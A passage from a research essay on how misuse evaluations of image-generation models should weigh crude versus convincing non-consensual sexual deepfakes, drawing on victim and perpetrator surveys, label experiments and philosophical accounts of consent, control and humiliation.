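A score based on the pass rate makes A look four times as dangerous as B, because it compares 80% with 20% and ignores how many images each model produces. Counting the images that pass is better, but it still sets *s* at 0, which treats crude fakes as harmless without anyone having argued that they are. If a developer required safeguards for any model that yielded 500 convincing images, A would get them and B would not. B could then be released without safeguards even if it were the more harmful model.

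Subtracting a baseline doesn't change how the two models compare. If existing tools already cause 200 units of harm and would continue to, both totals fall by 200 and B still overtakes A at 0.5. The baseline does matter for deciding whether either model adds enough harm to need safeguards.

The number of images each model produces can also determine which ranks as worse. If B yielded more than 4,000 images at the same 20% pass rate, it would be worse than A even with *s* at 0, because more than 800 would pass. With *s* at 0.25, that threshold drops to 2,125 images. Two evaluators could therefore agree on the harm of a crude fake and still disagree about which model is worse, because they expect different numbers of people to use each model.

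But where the volumes are roughly known, as in the original example, people disagree mainly about *s*. Someone who thinks these images do harm mainly by deceiving viewers will put *s* near 0 and worry about A, while someone who thinks the harm is mainly humiliation will put it much higher and worry about B.

Using a single number for *s* is a simplification, because one model can have different values for different harms. The value should be close to 0 for impersonation fraud but could be far higher for a picture made to mock someone. It may also vary with the person depicted and the audience. An average would be good enough if people used both models on the same mix of targets. But a free app may appeal to schoolchildren and an expensive generator to political operatives, in which case the two models need different values.

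The formula also counts each image separately and equally. It gives 1,200 crude pictures of one woman the same total as one picture each of 1,200 women, though few people would consider these the same event. It scores an image that nobody sees the same as one that reaches the subject's employer. It also classifies every image as either passing or failing, though the same picture may fool a stranger but not a friend. An evaluator could add terms for these factors, but would have to study the people depicted to set their values.

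## What harm do people report from fake sexual images of themselves?

People depicted in fake sexual images report humiliation, fear, harassment and damage to their relationships. They know the images are fake, so the harm cannot depend on deceiving them. Researchers have rarely recorded how convincing the images were, so it is harder to establish whether the harm depends on deceiving anyone else. In research on image-based sexual abuse in general, many people also say it did them no harm.

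### How many people report being depicted

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, conducted in May and June 2023. The polling company YouGov recruited participants to match each country's population by age, gender and region. Of those surveyed, 2.2% reported that someone had made deepfake pornography of them, shared it or threatened to share it. Men were more likely than women to report this. For instance, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said that someone had created such a video of them.

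*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, which draws on the same survey, gives two possible reasons why men report some kinds of image abuse so often. Blackmailers have recently been targeting men, and women may be less likely to find out that they have been abused, since perpetrators sometimes share images privately to bond with their friends.

The 2.2% covers only videos that respondents identified as deepfakes. While 1.2% said someone had made a deepfake video of them, 8.0% said someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. The difference presumably comes from still pictures, older kinds of editing, and videos whose origin the respondent didn't know. A count of deepfake videos therefore leaves out most of the people who say someone has faked a sexual image of them.

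The wording of the questions may also exclude crude fakes. Umbach and colleagues described deepfake pornography to respondents as "realistic-looking" and sometimes hard to recognise as fake. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) used the same phrase to explain deepfake nudes to teenagers. Someone whose head a classmate had clumsily pasted onto a pornographic photograph might reasonably have answered that no one had made a deepfake of them. If so, these surveys undercount people depicted in crude fakes, whose experience would best show whether realism matters.

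Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States in autumn 2024, and 6% said that someone had made deepfake nudes of them. That figure is not directly comparable with the adult figure because it includes photographs. Thorn also found that 84% of respondents believed deepfake nudes harm the person shown. Most respondents had no such experience, so the 84% measures young people's opinions, not the share of victims who suffered harm.

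People are also poor at predicting how they would react. Among young people who had not been depicted, 62% thought they would tell a parent or trusted relative, and 53% thought they would go to the police. Of the 82 who had been depicted, only 34% had told a parent or relative and 21% had gone to the police.

Respondents' reasons for their opinions are still useful because they wrote them in their own words. Among those who saw harm, 31% mentioned emotional or psychological effects, 30% mentioned reputation, and 25% said that people believe the images are real. A 15-year-old girl wrote that the person depicted has no way to prove that the image is fake, a concern that depends on viewers believing it. An 18-year-old objected that the practice dehumanises people by using them for pleasure without their consent, which would be equally true of an obvious fake.

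### What the people depicted describe

For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed 15 victims (11 women and four men) and 10 perpetrators in Australia in June 2024. A recruitment company invited people from its database, and each interview lasted 30 minutes to an hour. The interviewers asked about the effects of the abuse, but the article mainly covers what happened and why.

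The fuller sources on effects cover image-based sexual abuse in general. For *'It's Torture for the Soul'* (2021), McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 75 victims in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. They grouped the harms into social rupture (a break between life before the abuse and life after it), constancy, existential threat, isolation and constrained liberty. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* covers 3,189 people who had experienced at least one kind of image abuse, and reports the harms for all kinds together. Much of what researchers know about the effects of fakes therefore comes from studies that mix them with genuine images.

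Many accounts describe violation and a loss of control. When a woman whom Flynn and colleagues call Stella was leaving her partner, he put her head on pornographic pictures. She said he wanted to humiliate her in front of her family, and that "it was about control". In BOOM's *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them* (2026), victims describe deepfakes as feeling like "real images" that let others "see them naked", even though the body in the picture belongs to someone else or to nobody.

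Others are afraid because they can't find out who is involved or who has seen the images. Poppy, another of the Australian victims, learned about her image from an email that linked to a website, and she still doesn't know who sent it. A Polish woman in the ten-country survey was "terrified" that more people would see her images. This fear can continue even if nobody else ever sees them. A crude fake might relieve part of it, since the person depicted could expect viewers to notice that the image was fake, but she would still wonder who was looking and what they were saying about her.

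The image is often only one part of the abuse. In the ten-country survey, women were twice as likely as men to say that the perpetrator had also abused them in other ways. Over a third of the 957 victims in an earlier survey in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had experienced harassment. This makes the effect of the image hard to isolate. A woman whose former partner sends a fake to her friends, follows her home and calls her at night cannot easily say how much of her fear comes from the picture. If a researcher compared her with someone who was mocked once in a group chat, the two cases would differ in much more than the images.

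The response from authorities can add to the distress. Three of the 15 Australian victims tried to report the abuse to the police, who took no action in any of the cases. One woman reported it twice and was advised to change her phone number.

Fakes also reach workplaces and schools. Taylor was at work when she got messages about an account in her name that falsely claimed she had joined OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. One perpetrator, Jesse, sent fakes of a woman who worked for him to WhatsApp groups connected with their workplace, and to one that included her adult daughter. Flynn and colleagues do not report whether either woman lost her job. The Louisiana girl did lose her place at school, but the pictures led to this only indirectly, since the school expelled her for attacking a boy over AI-made nudes. These cases show how a fake can interfere with work or education,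 but not how often it does.

The account in Taylor's case mixed genuine pictures of her with fakes that put her face on another woman's naked body. Her name and the real photographs could make the fakes more believable than they would have been alone. A rater who saw only one of the fakes could not tell how convincing it was to her acquaintances.

Something similar can happen with an unaltered photograph. A Mexican man in the ten-country survey lost a relationship because someone implied that a photograph was recent. The implied date, rather than anything in the picture, apparently misled his partner. When respondents described other harms in their own words, they most often mentioned losing trust in others. Women were about one and a half times as likely as men to report damage to intimate relationships.

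Some people withdraw, as the headings "isolation" and "constrained liberty" suggest. Several respondents in the ten-country survey had changed their social circles to avoid the perpetrator. Döring and Le (2026) argue that people use deepfakes strategically to shame women journalists, activists and politicians, which threatens their freedom to speak and take part in politics. Creatives Unite's *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm* makes a related point about women whom users of the chatbot Grok digitally undressed in photographs. Neither source measures how many women have left public life or posted less because of such images, so this harm is plausible but its size is unknown.

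### People who report little or no harm

Image abuse does not affect everyone this way. In the ten-country survey, 61.4% of those who had experienced it reported at least one harm, and a third reported damage to their mental health. Because the questionnaire had no option for "no impact", many people chose "other" and explained. Of the 274 coded explanations, 74% described no impact. In the earlier survey of 957 victims, 38.9% reported neutral or positive feelings, such as finding the experience funny or flattering.

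*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* quotes people explaining their reactions to the images, mostly in terms of who had seen them. A Dutch woman wasn't troubled because the man had kept the footage to himself, and a young Mexican woman said that nothing had come out and no one knew. An Australian man described army friends "having a laugh". None of the people quoted says that the image did no harm because it looked fake, but this is weak evidence because many of the images were genuine. Still, the quotes suggest that circulation matters a good deal to the people depicted.

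Women more often reported humiliation, sadness and fear, while men more often found the experience acceptable or funny. Döring and Le attribute the heavier burden on women to sexual double standards, under which even a fake sexual image exposes a woman to shaming that men don't face. If they are right, two fakes could get the same realism score but have very different consequences because one shows a woman and the other a man.

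Reports of no harm also call for some caution. A Mexican man in the ten-country survey said he had kept quiet "so as not to be seen as weak". Ashanti, one of the Australian victims, stressed that no one had hurt her physically, but in the same answer described being "held hostage" with the photos. Flynn and colleagues suggest that playing down the harm may help victims cope. But some people really don't mind, and an average that left them out would overstate the harm.

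### Fakes that nobody believes

Several victims quoted by Flynn and colleagues describe fake images that could pass as real. Stella said that the pictures "did look very much like me". Zara's friend threatened to edit a photograph of her, boasting that no one would know it was fake and that he could tell people she had sent it to him. None of the quoted victims describes an image that carried a watermark or that every viewer recognised as fake.

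Perpetrators described the cases closest to open fakery. Luca made sexual images and videos of his male friends with other men for their pre-wedding parties, and had some of the images printed on T-shirts. Idris made one of a friend whom others were already teasing for "acting a bit gay". Idris thought such images were harmful when someone made them look real and shared them to damage a reputation, and harmless when they were "clearly done as a joke".

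Idris assumed, like an evaluator who ignores crude fakes, that an image must fool somebody to do harm. He may have been right about some of his friends. But nobody interviewed his friend or Luca's friends about these images, and a man whose friends are laughing at him has good reason to laugh along. Flynn and colleagues suggest that targeted men may feel pressure to deny being hurt. The perpetrators also had an interest in calling their behaviour harmless.

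Someone digitally altered photographs of Emilia into a naked image, which people showed around and sent to phones nearby. She thought the man responsible had meant it as a "very stupid joke" rather than an attempt to destroy her, but said that it went too far and "wasn't funny at all". Her account shows that a joking motive doesn't make an image harmless. The article doesn't record whether anyone who saw the image thought it was real, so it's unclear how much of the harm depended on viewers believing it was.

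Some young people share Idris's view. Of the 9% of Thorn's respondents who saw no harm in deepfake nudes, 28% said this was because the images are fake. One 16-year-old girl wrote that panic and fear disappear "as soon as everyone knows it's a deep fake". She was predicting how people would feel, and Thorn does not identify her as someone this had happened to.

Realism could also increase the harm without deceiving anyone. Creatives Unite argues that a lifelike image affects the person depicted emotionally even though she knows it is fake, and can leave her feeling as violated as if a real intimate image had been shared. On this account, a more realistic image may hurt her more because it looks so much like her own body. A realism score would then provide some information about harm, though not for the reason usually given.

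Stella's remark was about resemblance, which is different from realism. A drawing can unmistakably resemble a particular woman without deceiving anyone, and a flawless synthetic photograph may not look like anyone in particular. To test the Creatives Unite argument, an evaluator would need to ask separately whether people recognise the person in the picture and whether they take the picture for a photograph.

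Sometimes the harm comes from a threat, and no image exists. Eight of the 15 Australian victims had experienced a threat to create one. In a 2026 survey that Rebecca Umbach and colleagues conducted in three countries, 0.3% of respondents admitted threatening to share digitally altered images that did not exist. These cases have no output to score, but the threat may frighten people more when they know that convincing fakes are easy to make, as Zara's friend evidently expected. Advances in realism could therefore make threats more effective even when nobody uses the new model.

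### What perpetrators want

The same 2026 survey, reported in Hedrih's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (2026), covered 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these, 3.2% said they had created or shared AI-made sexual images of someone without consent, or threatened to share them. Their targets were most often current or former sexual partners.

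Of the people who created images, 22% wanted to destroy the target's reputation, as did 26% of those who shared them. Creators more often said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, and sharers more often said they did it for fun or as a joke. Money was a motive for 12% of creators and 20% of sharers.

So roughly three-quarters did not report intending to destroy anyone's reputation, the aim for which a believable fake seems most useful. The figures are approximate, because the 3.2% amounts to a few hundred people at most, and "it was a joke" is easier to admit than malice. Even so, a misuse evaluation that covered only perpetrators trying to pass off a fake as real would leave out many of the people who make these images.

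In the Australian interviews, Flynn and colleagues found four motives: money, curiosity, a wish to cause harm, and approval from friends. Realism can serve some of these motives and be irrelevant to others. It is most obviously useful for blackmail. After a video call with a stranger, Lincoln received a demand for money along with a fake nude made from a shirtless photo on his Facebook page. He refused to pay, and the blackmailer sent the image to one of his friends. Eugene, a perpetrator, took revenge on a former partner by impersonating him on three dating apps, with fake sexual images in private folders. Obviously fake images would have made that deception harder.

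Realism mattered differently to perpetrators who wanted approval. Louis's friends admired his skill and asked how he had made his images. The quality impressed them because they knew the images were fake. Luca wanted laughter, which a ridiculous image may get more easily than a convincing one. Seven of the ten perpetrators had also shared genuine intimate images without consent, which suggests that many of them made fakes as part of a wider habit.

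Convenience mattered more when the motive was curiosity. Malik was surprised at how easy it was to make an image, and Luca found a website through Google and put a picture in. Thorn's survey found a similar mix of motives among the 24 young people who admitted making deepfake nudes, including sexual curiosity, dares, and in one case revenge on a bully. About two-thirds had shared what they made, and roughly a quarter had shown it to the person depicted.

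A perpetrator's motive still poorly predicts the harm to the victim. *Shattering Lives and Myths*, a report on image-based sexual abuse, rejects the term "revenge porn" partly because many perpetrators are not seeking revenge, and argues for focusing on the harm to victims instead. Emilia's case supports this. Motives are more useful to an evaluator for predicting which images people will try to make, how many, and who they will send them to.

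### What the victim studies leave unknown

The previous section used *s* for the harm of a crude fake relative to a convincing one. Interviews are a poor way to estimate *s* because people choose whether to take part. Suppose 100 people are depicted in crude fakes and 100 in convincing ones, and 20 of the first group and 60 of the second suffer serious harm. If the others suffer none and all serious harm counts equally, *s* is 20/60, or one-third. But if only people who suffered serious harm agree to an interview, the interviewer will hear equally serious accounts from both groups and may conclude that *s* is 1. Interviewing more people recruited in the same way would not correct the error.

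Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because people who have told no one about the abuse may ignore a researcher's invitation, and interviews would then miss some of the worst harm. Zara was too embarrassed to go to the police or tell anyone. In the ten-country survey, 30.9% of those who had experienced image abuse had neither reported it nor told anyone. Flynn and colleagues don't know how many people received their invitations. Of the 33 who came forward and appeared eligible, 25 took part. With so few participants, even a perfect record of each image's quality would not have allowed a reliable comparison.

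Surveys that recruit people regardless of their experience reduce this problem, since they also reach those who were indifferent. But they find few people depicted in fakes. Thorn found 82, and asked what they had done in response rather than how the images had affected them. Umbach and colleagues invited all their respondents to add thoughts about deepfakes. None of the 1,296 relevant answers described the respondent's own experience of being depicted.

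None of these studies compares the reported harm from crude and realistic fakes, or separates the effects of fakes from those of genuine images. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* comes closest, because respondents said which kinds of abuse they had experienced. But it reports harm only for all kinds combined, and 13.9% of respondents had experienced more than one.

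Splitting the results by realism would not be enough either. If schoolchildren make most of the crude fakes and former partners make most of the convincing ones, any difference in harm might come from the perpetrator rather than the picture. A useful study would need to record how the image looked, who saw it, whether those people believed it, and what else the perpetrator did. Döring and Le describe experiments that vary the depicted person's age, gender or fame, but these measure how observers judge invented cases.

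## Does knowing that an image is fake make it less harmful or less wrong?

Americans judged a pornographic deepfake no less wrong when researchers told them it was labelled as fictional, though the same label made other kinds of deepfake seem substantially less wrong. Both findings are about onlookers' opinions, which may differ greatly from what the person in the video feels. No experiment appears to have asked people to compare a convincing and a crude version of the same sexual image.

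Harming someone is also different from wronging them. Someone is harmed when their life goes worse, for instance because they lose sleep or a job. Someone is wronged when another person denies them treatment they are entitled to. A stranger who walks through your house while you are out and touches nothing has wronged you, though you may be no worse off. *s*, the harm of a crude fake relative to a convincing one, measures only harm, whereas survey participants often answer questions about both, and philosophers who write about deepfakes mostly discuss wrongs.

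### Labelled and unlabelled deepfakes

The label experiment comes from *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021), which reports three studies of public attitudes. The main study used a representative sample of US adults, though *Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024) mistakenly places the participants in the UK. Kugler and Pace asked about pornographic and non-pornographic deepfake videos, with and without a label saying that the video was fictional.

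Participants considered pornographic deepfakes made without consent extremely harmful, and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for their creators. Labeling these videos as fake did not make them seem less wrongful to participants. They judged non-pornographic deepfakes much less harshly if the video was labeled, or if it didn't show the person doing something inherently defamatory, such as using illegal drugs.

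Kugler and Pace's participants clearly took the label into account when they judged non-pornographic videos, so overlooking or distrusting it is unlikely to explain why it had no effect on their judgments of pornographic ones. A fake video of someone taking drugs seems wrong mainly because it misleads viewers about that person, and a label corrects that. If pornographic deepfakes were wrong for the same reason, the label should have made them seem less wrong too. Participants apparently objected to something that remains even when viewers know the video is fake.

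Because of this difference, Kugler and Pace argued that American courts should treat bans on pornographic deepfakes like bans on sharing genuine intimate images without consent. Defamation law, which covers false claims that damage a reputation, would probably be the only way to deal with the other videos.

In a follow-up study, people judged making and sharing a pornographic deepfake to be as harmful as sharing a genuine intimate image without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. So they did not treat the image being fake as a mitigating factor. They may have assigned more blame because the deepfake case involved making the image as well as sharing it.

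The label result could also be due to a ceiling effect, in which answers bunch at the top of a scale and hide real differences. Suppose people rate wrongfulness from 1 to 7, but would give an unlabelled pornographic deepfake a 9 and a labelled one an 8 if they could. They would have to answer 7 both times, and the label would seem to do nothing. The same one-point drop would be visible for a non-pornographic deepfake that fell from 5 to 4. This could have happened, since participants saw pornographic deepfakes as extremely harmful. But people in the follow-up blamed the deepfake maker more than the person who shared a genuine image, so at least those answers weren't all at the top of the scale.

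Viewers can tell from either a label or visible crudeness that an image isn't genuine, but a labelled video can still look exactly like the person in it. Kugler and Pace's label addressed the deception but not the lifelikeness. Their result is therefore good evidence that people condemn sexual deepfakes for reasons other than deception. It is weaker evidence about a clumsy composite, which people might condemn less because it looks less like a real body. An evaluator could use the result to reject a rule that labelled sexual images don't count, but not to set *s* at 1.

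### Experiments that varied the people involved

Other researchers have kept the fakery the same and changed who made the image, whom it showed or what it was for. Fido, Rao and Harper (2022), in *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy predicts judgements*, gave 290 people in the UK a short story about Taylor, who is attracted to Ashley but cannot start a relationship. Taylor puts Ashley's face on the body of a porn performer and shares the videos with friends. Depending on the version, Ashley was a man or a woman, and either a barista or a celebrity. Participants then rated how far Ashley was to blame, how criminal Taylor's behaviour was and how much it would harm Ashley.

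A parallel study with 364 people compared videos that the maker also shared with videos made only for the maker's own sexual gratification. Across the two studies, people were more lenient when the victim was a celebrity or a man, and when the maker kept the videos private. Participants who scored higher on a test of psychopathic traits, such as callousness, were also more lenient. The story describes the videos as fake but doesn't specify whether Taylor's friends knew that, so participants who imagined the friends being fooled would have judged a different situation from those who imagined them laughing at an obvious fake.

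Brigham and colleagues asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something. The maker was either a partner or a stranger, and the motive was to harm them, to entertain or to get sexual pleasure. Each participant saw three of the 18 possible versions and, for each, rated how acceptable it was to make the video, share it privately, post it publicly, pass it on or go looking for it.

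Participants strongly opposed making such videos and opposed sharing them even more, especially if they showed a sexual act. Some found it more acceptable to seek the videos out. The researchers told everyone at the start that AI can produce realistic fakes, and none of the versions involved a crude video or a label. The study therefore shows that sexual content and sharing affect people's judgments, but it does not show whether realism does.

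In the largest of these experiments, *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (Eaton, Scott and colleagues, 2025), 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia saw computer-generated nudes. The researchers varied the race (Black, East Asian or white) and gender of the person in the picture, but not how realistic the picture was or how it was labelled. Participants thought that women suffered more harm than men, both when an image was made and when it was shared. Male participants saw less harm to victims than female participants did, and Americans blamed victims more than Britons and Australians did.

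American participants also thought that making an image harmed a Black woman less than a white or East Asian woman. Eaton and colleagues attribute this to gendered racism. These ratings are not evidence that Black women suffer less from fake nudes. An evaluator who used them to estimate distress would get a biased estimate that also depended on how many men were on the panel.

Brigham and colleagues came closer to the victim's position by asking people to imagine themselves in the video, but Thorn's survey showed that people can be wrong about their own reactions too.

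Observers' opinions are more useful for predicting what bystanders will do. Someone who thinks a fake is wrong may refuse to forward it, or may take the victim's side at work. But people answering a questionnaire alone risk nothing by disapproving, and may act differently in a group chat where their friends are laughing.

### Consent

In *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, Benn (2025) first considers two familiar explanations of what could be wrong with a sexual image that fools nobody, defamation and privacy, and finds both inadequate.

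Defamation requires a lie that damages someone's reputation by making them look depraved or ridiculous. But Benn points out that a person could object to a deepfake showing them having a kind of sex that nobody around them looks down on. Privacy seems closer to what victims complain about. But if someone makes a fake nude from a public photograph of a clothed woman, the photograph reveals nothing private, and neither does the nude, because the body isn't hers. Benn accepts that the fake may feel like a violation, but says nobody has intruded on her private life.

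Benn's own answer is consent. People who agree to have sex have not thereby agreed to be recorded, which is why guests have a complaint against a landlord who hides a camera in a holiday flat. Benn argues that pornography made by altering an ordinary photograph also needs separate consent, because it turns a picture of someone into something that viewers will use sexually. Putting an unaltered picture in a new setting can require consent too. A person who posts a holiday picture in a bikini hasn't agreed to its appearance on a hard-core pornography site.

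The argument also needs a link between the person and the final image, and Benn describes two. People may recognise her in it, or the image may derive from a photograph of her, even if the result is too blurred for anyone to recognise. Benn observes that someone who puts a cartoon filter over a genuine sexual photograph still needs the consent of the person in it. If that is right, poor image quality is no defence, and a clumsy composite made from a classmate's school photograph wrongs the classmate for the same reason a flawless one does.

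Image quality still matters a little in Benn's account, because the more an image resembles someone, the stronger that person's claim against it. A sexual image that borrowed a single pixel of skin colour from someone's photograph would probably not need that person's consent. Benn leaves open how weak the connection must be before consent is unnecessary. But even a crude fake can closely resemble someone, whether or not anybody believes it is real.

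Lack of consent cannot explain everything, because people routinely draw, parody and photoshop politicians without permission. Kugler and Pace's participants minded labelled, non-pornographic deepfakes much less, though the people depicted hadn't consented to those either. Benn avoids this problem by confining the argument to pornography. That fits the survey result well, but it makes the argument depend heavily on sex having a special status. Benn supports that status by analogy with sexual activity, where most people already accept that consent has special importance. Readers who doubt that sexual pictures are like sexual acts will find the argument less persuasive.

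Crude fakes made as jokes may not count as pornography. Benn adapts a definition by the philosopher Michael Rea, under which something is pornography if its maker could reasonably expect most of the intended audience to treat it as pornography. Luca, who put sexual fakes of his friends on T-shirts, presumably wanted people to laugh. If so, the T-shirts may not meet this definition, and an objection to them would have to rest on something else, such as humiliation.

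### Control over one's image

Some philosophers emphasize control. de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, noted that writers on the ethics of deepfakes had focused more on consequences such as blackmail, intimidation and sabotage than on the moral status of deepfakes themselves. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, discusses Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins's attempt to fill this gap. They argue that distributing a deliberately false representation of someone without consent is wrong unless something outweighs it. People have an interest in managing their own relationships, and on this view the distributor tampers with the social identity they use to do so.

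This could apply to an obvious fake. A woman whose colleagues have all seen a ridiculous sexual picture of her may find it harder to be just a colleague in the next meeting, whatever they believe about the picture. She would lose more control if they believed it, because she would also have to persuade them that the scene never happened. On Story and Jenkins's argument, deception therefore matters somewhat but isn't necessary for the wrong. The argument also depends on distribution, so it barely applies to a picture that its maker never shares.

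Kirkpatrick's own theory covers that case. People have an interest in deciding who may do what with their image, and Kirkpatrick thinks this interest matters in itself, whether or not harm follows when others ignore it. The comparison is with trespass, which wrongs a property owner even if the trespasser damages nothing. Kirkpatrick argues for a specific right against "algorithmic conscription", meaning the use of someone's face or other identifying features as raw material for a generator.

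For Kirkpatrick the process matters more than the result, so an AI-made nude with seven fingers on one hand would violate the right as surely as a perfect one. The theory's implications for a picture made with scissors and glue are less clear. No one is forced into an algorithmic process in that case, although the maker still ignores the person's wider interest in controlling their image. Benn's argument covers such pictures more easily because it requires only a photograph and a sexual use.

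Neither theory gives evaluators a value for *s*. Benn avoids relying on evidence about harm, partly because researchers have struggled to establish what effects pornography has. A new survey therefore can't overturn Benn's argument, but the argument also can't be used to determine whether a crude fake causes a tenth of the distress of a convincing one or all of it. The theories do give evaluators a reason to record crude sexual fakes instead of discarding them as failed attempts at deception.

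### Humiliation and contempt

Humiliation needs an audience, but the audience doesn't have to believe anything false. When classmates pass round a drawing of a schoolboy in a nappy, he knows they don't think he wears one. He is still humiliated, because they are laughing at him and each of them knows the others have seen the drawing.

Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, argues that sexual deepfakes mostly work as "visual coercion", in which someone uses a picture to force a degrading scene onto a woman's public identity. The aim is often to show power over her rather than to convince anyone that the scene took place.

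Mahr's main example is the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. In 2018 people circulated a fabricated pornographic video of her in retaliation for her outspokenness. According to Mahr, few people believed the video was real, but it led to a flood of sexual abuse and rape threats. Her case suggests that disbelief doesn't protect people from this kind of attack.

The case is good evidence that serious abuse can follow a video that most people disbelieve. It can't show that belief made no difference, because a few people did believe the video, and some of them may have been among those who threatened Ayyub. It also can't show how much the video added, because the people behind it were already hostile. If more people had believed the video, it might have done the same damage and also destroyed Ayyub's credibility as a journalist.

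*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) reports that the women most feared that a fake would spread quickly and that people would treat it as credible evidence. But the researchers also found that others were likely to blame, judge and shun a woman even when they knew the content was fake. Labeling an image as fake would address the main fear but might do little about the blame. Because the study concerns women's perceptions, it doesn't establish how often people in Bangladesh punish a woman for an image they know to be fake.

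Crudeness might even make humiliation worse. A picture that puts someone's head on an absurd body invites laughter that a plausible nude may not. But viewers may also find a clumsy picture so childish that they think less of the person who made it. Their reaction probably depends on how they already feel about the maker and the person depicted, which a realism score doesn't measure.

Contempt is a related explanation, but it doesn't require anyone other than the person depicted to see the image. The Prindle Institute's *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions* locates the harm in disrespect, because people who make such images ignore the depicted person's decisions about their own body. The philosopher Alex Fisher, in the article that Creatives Unite republished, adds that victims are horrified by the motives behind the images. Someone looked at an ordinary photograph of them and felt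 entitled to turn it into a nude. That person's attitude is real even though the nude is fake, so a watermark doesn't change it.

If contempt causes the harm, the same picture should hurt more coming from a vengeful former partner than from a curious classmate. But the motives that perpetrators reported to Umbach and colleagues suggest that open hostility motivates only some of these images.

Kirkpatrick replies that making the image without asking already expresses disregard, whatever the maker was thinking, because it treats another person's likeness as available for use. This is plausible, since a person can insult someone without meaning to. But it makes the contempt theory harder to test. If every fake made without consent expresses the same disregard, then differences in motive can't count for or against the theory, and the theory can't explain why some victims are devastated and others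 are barely bothered.

### Lifelike images that deceive nobody

Fisher also offers a psychological explanation in which realism matters even though nobody is deceived. People sometimes have emotions that conflict with what they know, which philosophers call "recalcitrant" emotions. Someone behind a barrier at the top of a tall building may be terrified while knowing they are safe, and a horror film can leave a viewer on edge all night. Fisher thinks a victim who sees a lifelike nude of herself reacts the same way. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, said she knew that AI-altered pictures of herself were AI, but that "viscerally inside it's very, very realistic".

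On this account, labelling an image as fake doesn't help the person depicted, because she already knows it is fake. Crudeness might help her, because a badly made picture is less likely to look like her own body. Some users of the social media site X defended AI-made sexual images of real women by calling them no more real than a *Tom & Jerry* cartoon. If Fisher is right, that defence fails for photorealistic pictures because they don't look like cartoons. It might have some merit for pictures that do, unless contempt or humiliation causes distress by itself.

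Fisher compares these images with assaults on people's avatars, the figures that represent them in virtual reality and online games. Women have reported serious distress after such assaults, although no one touched them. Fisher attributes this partly to how realistic virtual reality has become and partly to how strongly people identify with their avatars. Avatars are often far from photorealistic, so the comparison may suggest that identification can cause much of the harm even without fine detail. A teenager might identify strongly with a crude picture simply because it has her face and everyone at school calls it by her name.

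These explanations make different predictions about labels and crudeness:

| Why the image might injure someone | Would a label help? | Would visible crudeness help? |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers believe it | Yes | Yes |
| It looks like the person's own body | No | Yes |
| Someone used the person sexually without consent | No | No, if the link to the person remains |
| The person loses control over how others see them | Partly | Partly |
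| Others laugh at the person | A little | Unclear, as a ridiculous picture may get more laughs |
| It expresses contempt | No | Probably not |

The first row overstates how much labels help, because people can partly disbelieve a fake. In an experiment with 802 people, *Beyond Credibility* found that fake videos of a politician could leave viewers with a false impression even though they rated the videos low on credibility.

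Kugler and Pace's result counts against the first row as a full explanation of why people condemn sexual deepfakes. It doesn't distinguish among the others, since most of them also predict that a label will make little difference. An experiment could separate some of them by showing participants labelled pictures of invented people, some lifelike and some clumsy but equally recognisable. If participants judged the lifelike ones more harshly, that would support Fisher's account. If they judged both alike, consent or contempt would be a more likely explanation. The experiment wouldn't directly test the second row, which concerns what a person feels on seeing a picture of herself, because participants would be looking at pictures of other people.

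The explanations can also all be true at once. If a victim suffers in all the ways they describe, making the picture cruder would remove part of the harm, so *s* would be between 0 and 1. If a woman's ex-partner sends an obvious fake to her family, she may suffer mainly from the humiliation, and her *s* might be close to 1.

### Private fantasy

The best case for scepticism is an image that only its maker ever sees. Kirkpatrick discusses an example that the philosopher Carl Öhman devised in 2020. B uses pictures that A has posted online to make a pornographic deepfake of A. The technology makes it impossible for B to share the deepfake, or for A or anyone else to learn that it exists. Öhman thought most people would still say B had done something wrong.

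A sceptic can argue that if a sexual fantasy about A is permissible, B's deepfake should be too. Most people don't think it is wrong to have a sexual fantasy about an acquaintance who hasn't agreed to it, and the deepfake affects A no more than a fantasy would, since A's feelings, reputation and relationships don't change. On this view, the feeling that the deepfake is wrong may be a habit carried over from ordinary cases, where pictures leak.

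Öhman argues that private deepfakes belong to a wider system that degrades women, so we can't judge them as if they involved just two people. Benn and Kirkpatrick both take this seriously but think it misses the depicted person's own complaint. Kirkpatrick imagines a deepfake of a rich, straight, white Western man. Most people would probably say that its maker wronged him too, and the oppression of women can't fully explain that wrong.

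Kirkpatrick argues instead that a fantasy stays in the mind, while a deepfake takes data that carries someone's identity and turns it into an object. But Kirkpatrick also allows artistic depiction, which produces an object too. Suppose B were a gifted artist who drew A naked from memory. If the drawing is permissible and the deepfake isn't, the difference must lie either in the process, as Kirkpatrick believes, or in how lifelike the result is. A sceptic may suspect that people are reacting mainly to lifelikeness, in which case realism would affect how wrong an image seems even when there is nobody to deceive.

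Kirkpatrick concedes that the two sides have reached "a genuine intuition stalemate", and aims only to explain the wrong to people who already believe it exists. The surveys suggest that many people believe this, though less firmly than they object to sharing. Brigham and colleagues told participants to assume that they were unaware of the video, and participants still strongly opposed its creation. Fido and colleagues found that people judged videos more leniently when the maker kept them private. Neither study matches Öhman's example exactly, because participants may have worried that the video would leak.

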